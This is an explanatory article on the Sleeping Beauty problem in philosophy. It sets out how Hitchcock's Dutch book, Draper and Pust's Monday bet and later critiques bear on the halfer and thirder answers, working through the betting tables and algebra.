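# Draper and Pust on Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty

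## The Sleeping Beauty problem and Hitchcock's bets

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about what a rational person should believe when she has lost track of the time. Researchers put a woman, Beauty, to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep until the experiment is over. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her briefly again on Tuesday. Nothing in the room shows her what day it is. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

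*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) gave the version of the problem that philosophers now discuss, though the economists Piccione and Rubinstein had published a similar one three years earlier. Most answers are either 1/2 or 1/3, and one way to choose between them is to ask which bets each would lead Beauty to accept. In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock argued that Beauty exposes herself to a certain loss if she answers 1/2 but not if she answers 1/3. *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty* (Draper and Pust 2008) examined that argument and offered a replacement. The dispute is still open. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of 1/2, grants that philosophers have found sets of bets that guarantee a loss for either answer, and that many readers find the ones against 1/2 more convincing.

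### Three positions

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Everyone agrees that on Sunday Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2. When she wakes, it could be Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. The two tails situations belong to the same possible course of events and differ only in where Beauty is within it. A belief about one's place in a course of events, such as "today is Monday", is a self-locating belief.

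The quick argument for 1/2 is that Beauty learns nothing by waking, since she knew all along that she would wake. The quick argument for 1/3 is that about a third of wakings would follow heads if the researchers ran the experiment many times.

Elga's own argument for 1/3 does not depend on repeating the experiment. Suppose Beauty, on waking, learned that the coin had landed tails. Monday and Tuesday would look exactly alike to her, so she should give them equal credence. She should therefore also have given tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday equal credence before she learned the result. Now suppose she learned only that it is Monday. The researchers don't need the result until Monday night, so they could toss the coin after the Monday waking, and Elga holds that the timing should make no difference to her credence. If a fair coin has yet to be tossed, her credence in heads should be 1/2. So she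 should also have given heads-Monday and tails-Monday equal credence before she learned the day. All three situations get the same credence, so each gets 1/3. Someone who accepts this conclusion is called a thirder.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty should keep her Sunday credence of 1/2 in heads, because she has gained no new evidence about the coin. He split the remaining half evenly between the two tails situations. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, a person who learns *E* sets her new credence in *A* to her old credence in *A* conditional on *E*, which is her old credence in *A* and *E* together divided by her old credence in *E*. Lewis concluded that if Beauty then learns it is Monday, her credence in heads becomes 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. A Lewisian halfer therefore thinks a fair coin that may not have been tossed yet will probably land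 heads.

Double halfers avoid that result by answering 1/2 both before and after Beauty hears what day it is. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, gives a rationale for the view. Conditionalization suits evidence about what the world is like, which accumulates, but self-locating beliefs go out of date. Someone who believes that it is noon and then sees the clock at 12:01 has to give up the old belief. Briggs's rule for halfers therefore conditionalizes only on what a person learns about the world. Beauty learns nothing about the world when she hears that it is Monday, because she was going to wake on Monday however the coin fell.

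| Position | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Credence in heads once told it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

(The quarters in the last row assume that a double halfer divides her credence in tails evenly between the days. Briggs's rule leaves that open.)

Thirders also face an awkward result. Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, though she could have predicted the fall and nothing she learned about the coin explains it. Elga accepts this. He says she goes from treating her place in time as irrelevant to the coin to treating it as relevant, and that a perfectly rational person can do this without new information. But a bookmaker could try to exploit a predictable change in credence.

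### Why a sure loss is more than bad luck

Betting arguments use a person's credences to set the prices she considers fair for bets. If Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, then a ticket that pays $30 on heads is worth $15 to her. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. Only one ticket will pay, so she spends $1.20, gets back $1, and loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

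Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who founded this way of arguing, saw her mistake as a kind of inconsistency in her credences. The two tickets together are worth exactly $1, but she values them at $1 as a package and at $1.20 separately. Her 20-cent loss isn't bad luck, because it doesn't depend on the weather. Still, it would be odd to call the loss itself her mistake, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, such a person may never meet a bookmaker, may refuse to bet, or may meet one who takes the other side and hands her a guaranteed profit.

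In a diachronic Dutch book, the bookmaker offers the bets at different times. Inferring inconsistency from a sure loss takes more care here, because people are allowed to change their minds. Briggs distinguishes incoherence over time from self-doubt. A person who violates conditionalization loses in every possible world that fits her evidence, and Briggs counts this as incoherence. A person who merely suspects that she will reason badly tomorrow, perhaps because she is about to take a mind-altering drug, is also open to a Dutch book, but Briggs calls this self-doubt, and her suspicion may be sensible. A sure loss across time is therefore not enough to show inconsistency without knowing what causes the loss.

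### The bets that seem to refute thirders

On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty, for $15, a ticket that pays $30 on heads. When she wakes on Monday he sells her, for $20, a ticket that pays $30 on tails. A thirder has credence 2/3 in tails on waking, so $20 is a fair price by her lights. Her net results are these:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet on heads | +$15 | −$15 |
| Monday bet on tails | −$20 | +$10 |
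| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Conitzer (2015) explains in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that Hitchcock set out these bets in order to reject them. The problem is that the bookmaker sells the $20 ticket only on Monday. If he offered it every time Beauty woke, then after tails she would buy it twice, gain $10 each time, and finish $5 ahead after subtracting the $15 lost on Sunday's ticket. To guarantee his profit he must sell the ticket exactly once, so he has to know whether it is Monday or Tuesday, which Beauty does not know.

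A bookmaker with this kind of advantage can make anybody lose money. Briggs imagines a person whose credence in rain is 1/2 and who would therefore pay $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, or $5 for one that pays $10 if it stays dry. A seller who offers the rain ticket only when it will stay dry, and the dry ticket only when it will rain, takes $5 from her every time, even though there is nothing wrong with her credence of 1/2.

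Beauty also has a defence if she knows that the bookmaker sells the ticket only on Mondays, because she can then infer from his offer that it is Monday. Her credence in tails drops to 1/2, so the ticket is worth $15 to her and she turns it down at $20.

Choosing the day at random does not help the bookmaker. Suppose that after tails he flips a second coin to decide whether to approach her on Monday or Tuesday. A thirder who knows this gives credence 1/3 to "heads, and he makes an offer today". She also gives 1/3 to "tails, and he makes an offer today", which is half of 1/3 for Monday plus half of 1/3 for Tuesday. When the offer comes, she therefore considers heads and tails equally likely. Any scheme that offers an informed thirder exactly one waking ticket per experiment will bring her credence in heads back to 1/2, and at that credence she does not buy.

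### Hitchcock's bets against halfers

Hitchcock's remedy was to have the bookmaker go to sleep when Beauty does. The researchers wake him when they wake her and give him the same drug, so he never knows what day it is or whether he has already sold her a bet. He must therefore make the same offer at every awakening. A waking bet is a bet offered in this way, at each awakening while Beauty does not know the day.

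On Sunday the bookie sells Beauty a $15 ticket that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. At each awakening he sells her a $10 ticket that pays $20 if it lands heads. A halfer considers both prices fair.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet on tails | −$15 | +$15 |
| Waking bet on heads, Monday | +$10 | −$10 |
| Waking bet on heads, Tuesday | no bet | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

The halfer loses $5 however the coin lands because she makes two waking bets after tails and only one after heads. She is indifferent to bets at fair prices and might decline them, so Briggs adds a tiny bonus to each payoff to make her want them. With a bonus unit of one cent, she accepts every bet and loses $4.97.

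A thirder does not buy. For her the waking ticket is worth a third of $20, or $6.67, and the bookmaker is asking $10. One might suspect that he could catch her too by adjusting his prices, and a little algebra shows that he cannot. Let *h* be Beauty's credence in heads on waking. The bookmaker sells her a waking ticket that pays *S* dollars on heads, at her own price of *hS*. (A negative *S* means that he buys the ticket from her.) On Sunday he makes an even-money bet with her, by which she gains *X* dollars on tails and loses *X* on heads. Her totals are:

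- after heads, −*X* + (1 − *h*)*S*
- after tails, *X* − 2*hS*

The two totals add up to (1 − 3*h*)*S*. For a sure loss both must be negative, so their sum must be negative. If *h* is greater than 1/3, the bookmaker can make the sum negative by selling Beauty waking tickets, then choose *X* to spread the loss evenly over heads and tails. Hitchcock's figures are the case where *h* is 1/2, *S* is 20 and *X* is 15. If *h* is less than 1/3, the same method works if he buys waking tickets from her instead. If *h* is exactly 1/3, the sum is zero whatever he does, so anything she loses on one side of the coin she gains on the other. So if the argument works, it singles out 1/3, since a credence of 1/4 exposes Beauty to a sure loss just as 1/2 does.

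The derivation assumes that Beauty trades at the prices her credences suggest. The philosophers Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb denied this in 2006. Whether she does may also depend on whether she judges a bet by what accepting it would cause or by what accepting it would indicate.

### Information, deception and Halpern's bets

Hitchcock's rule was that the bookmaker may not know anything that Beauty does not. Briggs thinks this wording is misleading because the bookmaker's state of mind is irrelevant, since he could deceive Beauty without meaning to. Briggs instead requires that the bookmaker behave as Beauty expects, so that she would still accept the bets if she were fully informed about them. Conitzer makes a related correction and notes that Hitchcock had also seen the point. A bookmaker might have no idea what day it is but have an assistant who quietly keeps him out of the room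 on Tuesdays. He would be as ignorant as Beauty, but the book against thirders would be no fairer, because the betting process as a whole would still use the day of the week.

One can test for both faults by telling Beauty the entire betting strategy on Sunday. A thirder who hears about the Monday-only ticket stops buying it. A halfer who hears about Hitchcock's sleeping bookmaker learns nothing that changes her credence on waking, so if she would have paid $10 for the ticket before hearing the strategy, she still will. Conitzer thinks a book of Hitchcock's kind points to some real irrationality mainly because the victim can know the whole strategy and still lose.

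The test matters for a rival set of bets from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who defends an answer of 1/2. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern has Beauty pay $15 on Sunday for a ticket that pays $30 on heads, and offers her on waking, for $20, a ticket that pays $30 on tails. These are the figures from the book that Hitchcock rejected, and again a thirder seems bound to lose $5. Briggs describes the bookmaker as selling the waking ticket on Monday, and dismisses the book as deceptive for the reason already given. But Halpern's bookmaker offers the ticket at every awakening, on the understanding that it counts only once per experiment. If the coin lands tails and Beauty accepts on both days, she pays $20 once and collects $30 once. This scheme passes the test, because nobody needs to know the day to run it and Beauty can hear all about it in advance.

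Its weakness is the assumption that a thirder must consider $20 a fair price for such a ticket. She thinks her three possible situations are equally likely. Heads costs her $20, so she breaks even in expectation only if she counts a gain of $10 under tails-Monday and another $10 under tails-Tuesday. But after tails there is just one gain of $10, shared between the two awakenings. If she counts $5 at each, the ticket has an expected value of minus $3.33 and she should refuse it. If she assumes that she accepts on the other day regardless, then accepting today adds nothing after tails and still costs $20 after heads, which is worse. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* takes Halpern to have shown that thirders are open to a Dutch book too, but he has shown this only for a thirder who counts the same $10 at both awakenings. Whether she should do so depends on how she ought to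 think about her choice on the other day. Hitchcock's waking bet raises the same difficulty for halfers.

Halpern, who admits that his ticket is "somewhat nonstandard", draws the more modest and less disputable lesson that Beauty's bets reflect the payment rule as well as her credence. If she guesses the result at each awakening and wins $1 for every correct guess, she earns $1 on average by always saying tails and 50 cents by always saying heads. She should therefore say tails even if her credence in each is 1/2. If she is instead paid once per experiment, she has no reason to prefer either guess. When a person does not know what time it is, there is no obvious payment rule to choose.

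### What Draper and Pust claim

Draper and Pust claim in their abstract that Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism of Hitchcock is unconvincing, but that there are still serious reasons to worry about whether Hitchcock's argument succeeds. They also claim that one can construct a new diachronic Dutch book for 1/3 that avoids these worries. Their paper therefore defends betting arguments for the thirder's answer and faults Hitchcock only for the particular bets he chose.

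Hitchcock objected that the bookmaker in the Monday-only book against thirders knows too much. In his own book, the bookmaker sleeps through the experiment so that the same objection doesn't apply. Conitzer attributes a different worry to Draper and Pust, about whether a halfer who takes both awakenings into account would buy the $10 ticket. Their new book avoids the question by offering the later bet only after someone has told Beauty that it is Monday.

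## Whether a halfer should accept the waking bets

Hitchcock's argument assumes that a halfer will buy the $10 ticket every time she wakes. But someone who considers heads and tails equally likely can still have a good reason to turn down an even-money bet. Critics of Hitchcock have suggested two such reasons: Beauty gets an extra offer only when the ticket will lose, and if she buys today, she can expect to buy on the other day too.

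### Forged money and imagined bets

Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, accept that 1/3 is the only credence that keeps Beauty safe from a Dutch book if she bets as her credence suggests, but they deny that she should bet that way. Philosophers already knew of other cases where people shouldn't bet as their credences suggest, such as when they bet against someone who has more information. Bradley and Leitgeb think Hitchcock has unintentionally found a new one.

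In their Forgery case, a bookmaker tosses a fair coin and then offers someone an even-money bet on heads. The money is real if the coin landed tails, but if it landed heads, a trickster has swapped everybody's notes for perfect forgeries. With $10 at stake, she loses $10 after tails and wins worthless notes after heads, so her expected loss is $5. Better odds wouldn't help, because they would only win her more forged notes. Yet the offer looks the same either way, so she learns nothing about the coin from it and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. The case needs the forgeries because, if the bookmaker simply made no offer after heads, she could infer tails from an offer, and her credence would change along with her betting.

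The Hallucination case is closer to Sleeping Beauty. If a coin lands tails, a person receives two real offers of an even-money bet on heads, one after the other. If it lands heads, she receives one real offer and hallucinates another, in an order she doesn't know. She can't tell which of four situations she is in, so she gives each a credence of 1/4.

| Situation | Credence | Gain from accepting, at stake *s* |
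|---|---|---|
| Tails, first offer | 1/4 | −*s* |
| Tails, second offer | 1/4 | −*s* |
| Heads, real offer | 1/4 | +*s* |
| Heads, hallucinated offer | 1/4 | 0 |

The expected value of accepting is −*s*/4, or −$2.50 on a $10 stake. She should decline, although her credence in heads is still 1/2. Bradley and Leitgeb think the same is true of Beauty. Beauty is asleep in the case where the other person hallucinates an offer, and because of the amnesia she can't tell whether an offer is her second. They value the Monday bet at zero and the Tuesday bet at less than zero, since a Tuesday bet on heads always loses. Beauty doesn't know which bet she is facing, so they conclude that she should refuse.

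Draper and Pust call this criticism unconvincing. Bradley and Leitgeb do not apply their method to a Beauty with Lewis's credences, but doing so also counts against the criticism. Her credence is 1/2 in heads-Monday and 1/4 in each tails situation, so the expected value of accepting is *s*/2 − *s*/4 − *s*/4 = 0, and the bet is fair by her credences. The person in Hallucination places half of her credence in heads on a situation where there is no bet. Beauty has no such situation to consider, because she sleeps through Tuesday if the coin landed heads, so every offer she hears is real.

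In both of the invented cases, the fair price depends on the probability of heads given that the offer is real. That probability is 0 in Forgery and 1/3 in Hallucination, where one of the three equally likely real offers follows heads. A halfer who wakes in the experiment already knows that her offer is real, and her credence in heads is still 1/2. If she saw herself as someone in Hallucination who has just learned that her offer is real, her credence would be 1/3, which would make her a thirder. So the analogy doesn't help halfers much.

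Bradley and Leitgeb's negative total fits a different choice, in which Beauty considers on Sunday whether to buy the $10 ticket at every waking. On average, she would break even on Monday's ticket and lose $5 on Tuesday's, since there is a half chance that she will buy Tuesday's ticket and lose $10. But when she wakes, she has to decide about only one ticket, and it isn't obvious that she should count the other.

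### Counting the other day's ticket

Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would cause, while evidential decision theorists judge it by what one would expect given that one performs it. They usually agree, but they can disagree when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. Buying a ticket on Monday doesn't cause Beauty to buy one on Tuesday, because the drug erases her memory of the first purchase. But she is the same person with the same evidence and the same offer on both days, so her choice on one day is an excellent sign of her choice on the other.

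The philosopher Frank Arntzenius noticed in 2002 that this affects how Beauty should bet, and Conitzer says that Draper and Pust raised the point against Hitchcock's Dutch book. An evidential halfer reasons that if she buys the ticket now, she gains $10 after heads but loses $20 after tails, because then she buys it on both days. The expected value of buying is 10/2 − 20/2 = −5 dollars. Declining is worth $0, so she declines, and Hitchcock's book fails.

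A causal halfer treats the other day's choice as something she can't influence. Let *q* be her credence that she buys on the other day if the coin landed tails. The expected value of buying now is 10/2 − (10 + 10*q*)/2 = −5*q*, and the expected value of declining is −10*q*/2 = −5*q*. She is therefore indifferent whatever the value of *q*, and a one-cent bonus is enough to make her buy. As Briggs points out, Hitchcock's book works against her.

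The evidential halfer will still buy a waking ticket that pays $20 on heads if it costs no more than $6.67. At that price, she gains $13.33 after heads and loses $13.33 over two days after tails. The causal thirder would pay the same price, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching them bet. The halfer's betting odds therefore differ from her credence, which is a drawback for her. *Bayesian Beauty* observes that many philosophers accept such a gap, but that the gap makes it harder to interpret credences as betting odds in general. The standard betting argument that credences should obey the rules of probability relies on that interpretation.

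### Four kinds of Beauty

Suppose a waking bet gains Beauty *x* dollars if the coin landed heads and *y* dollars at each waking if it landed tails. One of these amounts is normally negative, meaning a loss. Whether she accepts depends on her credence and her decision theory.

| Beauty | Accepts the waking bet if | Dutch book against her |
|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | *x* + *y* > 0 | Hitchcock's |
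| Causal thirder | *x* + 2*y* > 0 | none |
| Evidential halfer | *x* + 2*y* > 0 | none |
| Evidential thirder | *x* + 4*y* > 0 | Briggs's |

A thirder gives tails double weight because two of her three equally likely situations follow tails, while an evidential decision theorist does so because she expects to make the bet twice. Either reason alone gives the right total, since a Beauty who accepts at every waking gains *x* after heads and 2*y* after tails.

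The two Beauties in the middle rows are safe because they accept a waking bet only if accepting it at every waking makes money on average over heads and tails, and they judge Sunday's bets by the same standard. A package of such bets makes money on average, so it can't lose money on both heads and tails. Briggs proves a more general result, for any finite number of possible outcomes and wakings, by comparing Beauty with an imaginary person who bets only once in each outcome. The proof assumes that Beauty bets the same way at wakings she can't tell apart, that her own choice is no evidence about the coin, and that accepting a bet gains or loses her nothing beyond its payoff.

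The evidential thirder counts the second waking twice over, and Briggs constructs a book that exploits this:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$15 | −$15 |
| Waking bet, Monday | −$20 | +$5 |
| Waking bet, Tuesday | no bet | +$5 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

On waking, an evidential thirder gives credence 2/3 to tails and expects to gain $10 in that case. The waking bet is therefore worth −20/3 + 20/3 = 0 to her, and a tiny bonus would lead her to accept it. A causal thirder expects to gain only $5 from accepting if the coin landed tails, so she values the bet at −$3.33 and refuses it.

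Briggs concludes that causal theorists should be thirders and evidential theorists should be halfers. If so, Hitchcock can't refute a credence of 1/2 with these bets unless he also defends causal decision theory.

### Whether the causal halfer is irrational

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, agrees that a causal halfer will lose money by buying the bets, but denies that this makes her irrational.

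He compares Beauty to a player in a game with two boxes. Depending on a fair coin, both boxes contain $60 or both are empty. The player may open her own box and keep whatever is inside, but she pays $40 if it is empty. She also pays $40 if the other player opens the other box and it is empty. Opening her box makes her $10 better off on average, whatever the other player does. But if both players open their boxes, she loses $10 on average, and if neither does, she loses nothing. The same is true for the other player, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other player is her clone and will choose exactly as she does, an evidential decision theorist leaves the box shut, while a causal decision theorist opens it.

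Beauty is in the same position, with her other waking in place of the clone, if she can pay $40 at each waking for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. If she has also paid $65 on Sunday for a ticket that pays $140 on tails, a causal halfer loses exactly $5 either way. Schwarz replies that, given that she buys on the other day, refusing today would turn a loss of $5 into an expected loss of $15. When a commenter objected that no rational person could accept such a bet, he answered that if refusing were rational, Beauty would expect to refuse on the other day too. Buying today would then gain her $10 on average, so a causal theorist ought to buy.

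Schwarz considers this a form of Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a fortune in the closed box only if he predicted that the player would take it alone. People who take both boxes usually end up poorer, but causal decision theorists defend their choice because it can't affect what is already in the closed box.

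The problem with this defence is that a causal thirder faces no dilemma. She values the $40 ticket at 60/3 − 80/3, or minus $6.67, and refuses it without considering the other day. The halfer is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with herself only because her credence in heads is 1/2. Schwarz can reasonably reply that people should base their credences on evidence, not on a wish to avoid dilemmas, but that means giving up the idea that the bets can show which credence is right.

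Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, gives some support to each side. One of his games has no coin. Beauty wakes three times, with amnesia between wakings, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that she does the same thing at the other two wakings. If she presses Left at both, pressing Right now raises her total from $200 to $300. If she presses Right at both, pressing Right now raises it from nothing to $100. A causal theorist therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, when she could have had $200 by always pressing Left. Nobody disputes her credences, so a disappointing total doesn't always mean that a person's credences are wrong.

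In that game, the value of each press depends on the others. Conitzer calls a game additive if each choice adds the same amount to the total whatever Beauty chooses at other wakings, and doesn't affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she does. Hitchcock's waking bets are additive. Conitzer proves that in any additive game, a causal thirder who decides separately at each waking will maximise her expected total, as calculated on Sunday, but a causal halfer may not. Suppose Beauty can choose Left, which pays $3 at a heads waking, or Right, which pays $2 at a tails waking. On waking, the halfer values Left at $1.50 and Right at $1, so she chooses Left. Over the whole experiment, always choosing Left is worth $1.50 on average, while always choosing Right is worth $2.

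Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, reaches a similar result for a Beauty who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible and sizes her bets by the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing what share of her money to risk. She does best by betting as a thirder, which also protects her from Dutch books, while a halfer is still vulnerable to them.

These results favour 1/3 for causal theorists who care about the Sunday calculation. But Conitzer doubts that his proof settles the matter, since a halfer can insist that, once awake, she should maximise her expected payoff given her present beliefs. She can also adopt evidential decision theory, but he has a separate argument against that.

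### White, black and grey rooms

Briggs's proof that evidential halfers are safe covers cases in which every waking looks the same. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer describes a case in which the wakings look different. Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, with amnesia in between. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Four sequences are equally likely: white then grey, white then black, black then white, and black then grey.

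When Beauty wakes in a white room, she can rule out black then grey. Each of the other three sequences has exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders agree that each has a probability of 1/3. The bookmaker makes two kinds of offer:

- On Sunday, he sells Beauty a $20 ticket that pays $42 if Tuesday's room is grey.
- Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a $24 ticket that pays $33 if Tuesday's room is not grey.

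If Tuesday's room is grey, she gains $22 on the Sunday ticket and loses $24 on the only other ticket she buys. If it isn't grey, she loses $20 on the Sunday ticket and gains $9 on each of the two other tickets she buys. She loses $2 overall either way. The bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks, since both can see the colour of the room.

Everyone will buy the Sunday ticket, which is worth $21 on average. A causal theorist who wakes in a white room refuses the $24 ticket because it gives her a 2/3 chance of gaining $9 and a 1/3 chance of losing $24, for an expected loss of $2. An evidential theorist reasons that if she buys in a white room, she would surely buy in a black one. She therefore sees a 2/3 chance of gaining $18 and a 1/3 chance of losing $24, for an expected gain of $4. She buys the ticket, and she does the same in a black room for the same reason.

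According to Conitzer, her mistake is that she counts her black-room purchases only when they win. Buying in a black room loses money only if the sequence is black then grey, and that is the one sequence she rules out when she sees white walls. Amnesia isn't essential to the problem. Conitzer also describes a pair of psychological twins, one who wakes for the white rooms and one for the black, who share a bank account and lose the same $2.

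An evidential theorist could object that white-room and black-room wakings are merely "symmetric", and that what she does in one room is no evidence of what she would do in the other. Conitzer replies that this would be very strange to believe. If we see someone being kind to a person on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. We could even suppose that a brain scan has shown Beauty that the colour of a room has no effect on her decisions. The argument works if an evidential theorist is certain to lose in just one version of the story, even if she might be safe in others.

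This reply seems right, and it is awkward for halfers. Halfers and thirders have the same credences in the white room, so the fault must lie with evidential decision theory. But an evidential halfer avoids Hitchcock's book only by relying on that theory. According to Conitzer, she makes two mistakes, one about probabilities and one about payoffs, which happen to cancel out when all her wakings look alike.

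In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Jiaxuan Zhang nevertheless uses evidential decision theory to argue for 1/2, and gives three objections to using causal decision theory. The first is that causal decision theory suits cases like Newcomb's problem, where the other relevant facts are already in the past, whereas on Monday Beauty hasn't yet made her Tuesday choice. But causal decision theory depends on whether Beauty can influence something, not on when it happens, and the amnesia prevents her Monday choice from influencing her Tuesday one.

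Zhang also argues that a causal halfer who foresees the loss can refuse to take part in the experiment, or ask the researchers to stop it when she hears about the waking bet. That would save her money, but it would not remove the conflict between her judgment that each bet is acceptable and her judgment of the whole package, which the Dutch book is supposed to reveal.

Finally, Zhang imagines that the researchers wake Beauty 100 times after tails. A causal halfer who bought a $10 ticket at each waking would lose $1,000, while an evidential halfer would refuse from the start. A causal thirder would also refuse, because her credence in heads would be only 1/101. The example therefore counts against combining causal theory with a credence of 1/2, and a thirder will say that the halfer should give up the credence. Zhang cites Conitzer's paper but does not answer the three-room argument, so the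 evidential halfer in this defence would still buy the $24 tickets.

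## The bet offered once Beauty knows it is Monday

Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, describes Draper and Pust's Dutch book as a simple pair of bets. The bookmaker sells Beauty one on Sunday, when her credence in heads is 1/2, and the other on Monday, after someone has told her the day. By then a Lewisian halfer's credence in heads has risen to 2/3, and the bookmaker can profit from the difference. This Dutch book does not use Hitchcock's troublesome waking ticket.

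The figures here are an illustration in the style of Hitchcock's, not Draper and Pust's own. On Sunday the bookmaker charges $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails. Once Beauty knows it is Monday, he charges $20 for a ticket that pays $30 on heads. A Lewisian halfer considers both prices fair.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet on tails | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday bet on heads | +$10 | −$20 |
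| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Any Monday credence other than 1/2 would expose her to a sure loss in the same way. The algebra is the same as for Hitchcock's book, except that after tails she buys one ticket instead of two. If *c* is her credence in heads once she knows it is Monday, and the Monday ticket pays *S* dollars on heads, her totals after heads and after tails add up to (1 − 2*c*)*S*. The bookmaker sells her the ticket if *c* is above 1/2 and buys it from her if *c* is below 1/2. If *c* is 1/2, the sum is zero and he can't guarantee a profit.

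### Why the earlier worries lapse

This bookmaker makes his second offer only on Monday, like the bookmaker in the Dutch book against thirders that Hitchcock rejected. But here Beauty already knows that it is Monday, so she learns nothing from the offer and it gives him no advantage. He could explain the whole scheme to her on Sunday and she would still buy. Bradley and Leitgeb's objection to Hitchcock's book doesn't apply either, because Beauty gets one Monday offer however the coin lands.

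The choice between causal and evidential decision theory also stops mattering. Buying the ticket on Monday can't be evidence that she buys it on Tuesday, since nobody offers it then. The Monday ticket is therefore worth (2/3 × $10) − (1/3 × $20) = 0 to her on both theories, and a one-cent bonus would make her want it. Briggs points out that Draper and Pust can reasonably assume that Beauty bets according to her credences, because once she knows the day, there is only one point in time she could be at in each possible course of events.

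Still, a person who faces a sure loss across time need not be irrational. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires a person who is certain what her credence will be tomorrow to adopt it today, but *Bayesian Beauty* gives two exceptions: she may expect to lose relevant evidence, or she may expect not to know what time it is tomorrow, though knowing would change her credence. The second exception applies to the thirder, whose credence falls to 1/3 when she wakes. She doesn't know it is Monday, and if she did she would return to 1/2. Neither exception applies to a Lewisian halfer whose credence is 2/3 once she knows it is Monday, since she remembers Sunday and nobody has given her the drug yet. Conitzer thinks this arguably makes her violation more serious than the thirder's.

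### From the Monday credence to the waking credence

So far the bets support a credence of 1/2 only after Beauty learns the day. Nobody bets with her while she is unsure of it, so reaching 1/3 also requires assuming that she splits her credence in tails evenly between Monday and Tuesday, and that she conditionalizes when she hears that it is Monday.

Let *h* be her credence in heads on waking. All of it belongs to heads-Monday, because she sleeps through the Tuesday after heads. Tails-Monday gets (1 − *h*)/2. When she learns it is Monday, her credence in heads becomes

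*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/2) = 2*h*/(1 + *h*).

Setting this equal to 1/2 gives 4*h* = 1 + *h*, so *h* = 1/3. Lewis's waking credence of 1/2 becomes 2/3, which is too high, and a waking credence of 1/4 becomes 2/5, which is too low. A thirder's credence falls to 1/3 but returns to 1/2 before the second bet is offered, so the bookmaker can't exploit the fall.

Elga's argument for 1/3 also uses the even split. Briggs reports two objections from the philosopher Brian Weatherson to dividing credence evenly between situations that feel alike. The first is that credence can't be spread evenly over infinitely many situations in the usual way, which doesn't matter with only two wakings. The second is that a person who has no idea where she is may not have a precise credence, which could undermine the exact figure of 1/3.

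It does much less to defend a credence of 1/2 in heads. Suppose Beauty gives tails-Tuesday a credence of *t*, however she arrives at it. Learning that it is Monday raises her credence in heads from *h* to *h*/(1 − *t*), which equals 1/2 only if *h* = (1 − *t*)/2. If *t* is 0.1, for example, *h* must be 0.45. So *h* must be below 1/2 whenever *t* is positive. A halfer who conditionalizes can avoid the Dutch book only if she is certain, on waking, that it is Monday. But a Tuesday waking feels the same, so she would then be wrongly certain that it is Monday.

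### Whether conditionalization is at fault

Lewis devised the standard Dutch book argument for conditionalization, and he reached a credence of 2/3 in heads by conditionalizing. Silvia Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that the Dutch books against halfers do not undermine conditionalization, though Lewis's case might suggest otherwise.

Milano's model has four situations, because it includes the Tuesday after heads that Beauty sleeps through. Heads and tails begin with a probability of 1/2 each. Let *α* be the probability that it is Monday given heads, and *β* the probability that it is Monday given tails. When Beauty wakes, she rules out heads-Tuesday and conditionalizes:

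- on waking, her credence in heads is *α*/(1 + *α*)
- once she knows it is Monday, it is *α*/(*α* + *β*)

A thirder sets both numbers at 1/2. Lewis's answers follow from *α* = 1 and *β* = 1/2, and the double halfer's from setting both at 1, which is the certainty about Monday just described. On this account, all three conditionalize and disagree only about the starting probabilities. Milano prefers the thirder's, because the experiment lasts two days either way and Beauty has no reason to favour one day over the other. Lewis's choice also oddly implies that if it is Tuesday, Beauty is certain to be awake, when in fact she has a half chance of sleeping through it. A Lewisian can answer that a day Beauty never experiences shouldn't count as a day it might be, though Milano thinks this misunderstands what Beauty observes.

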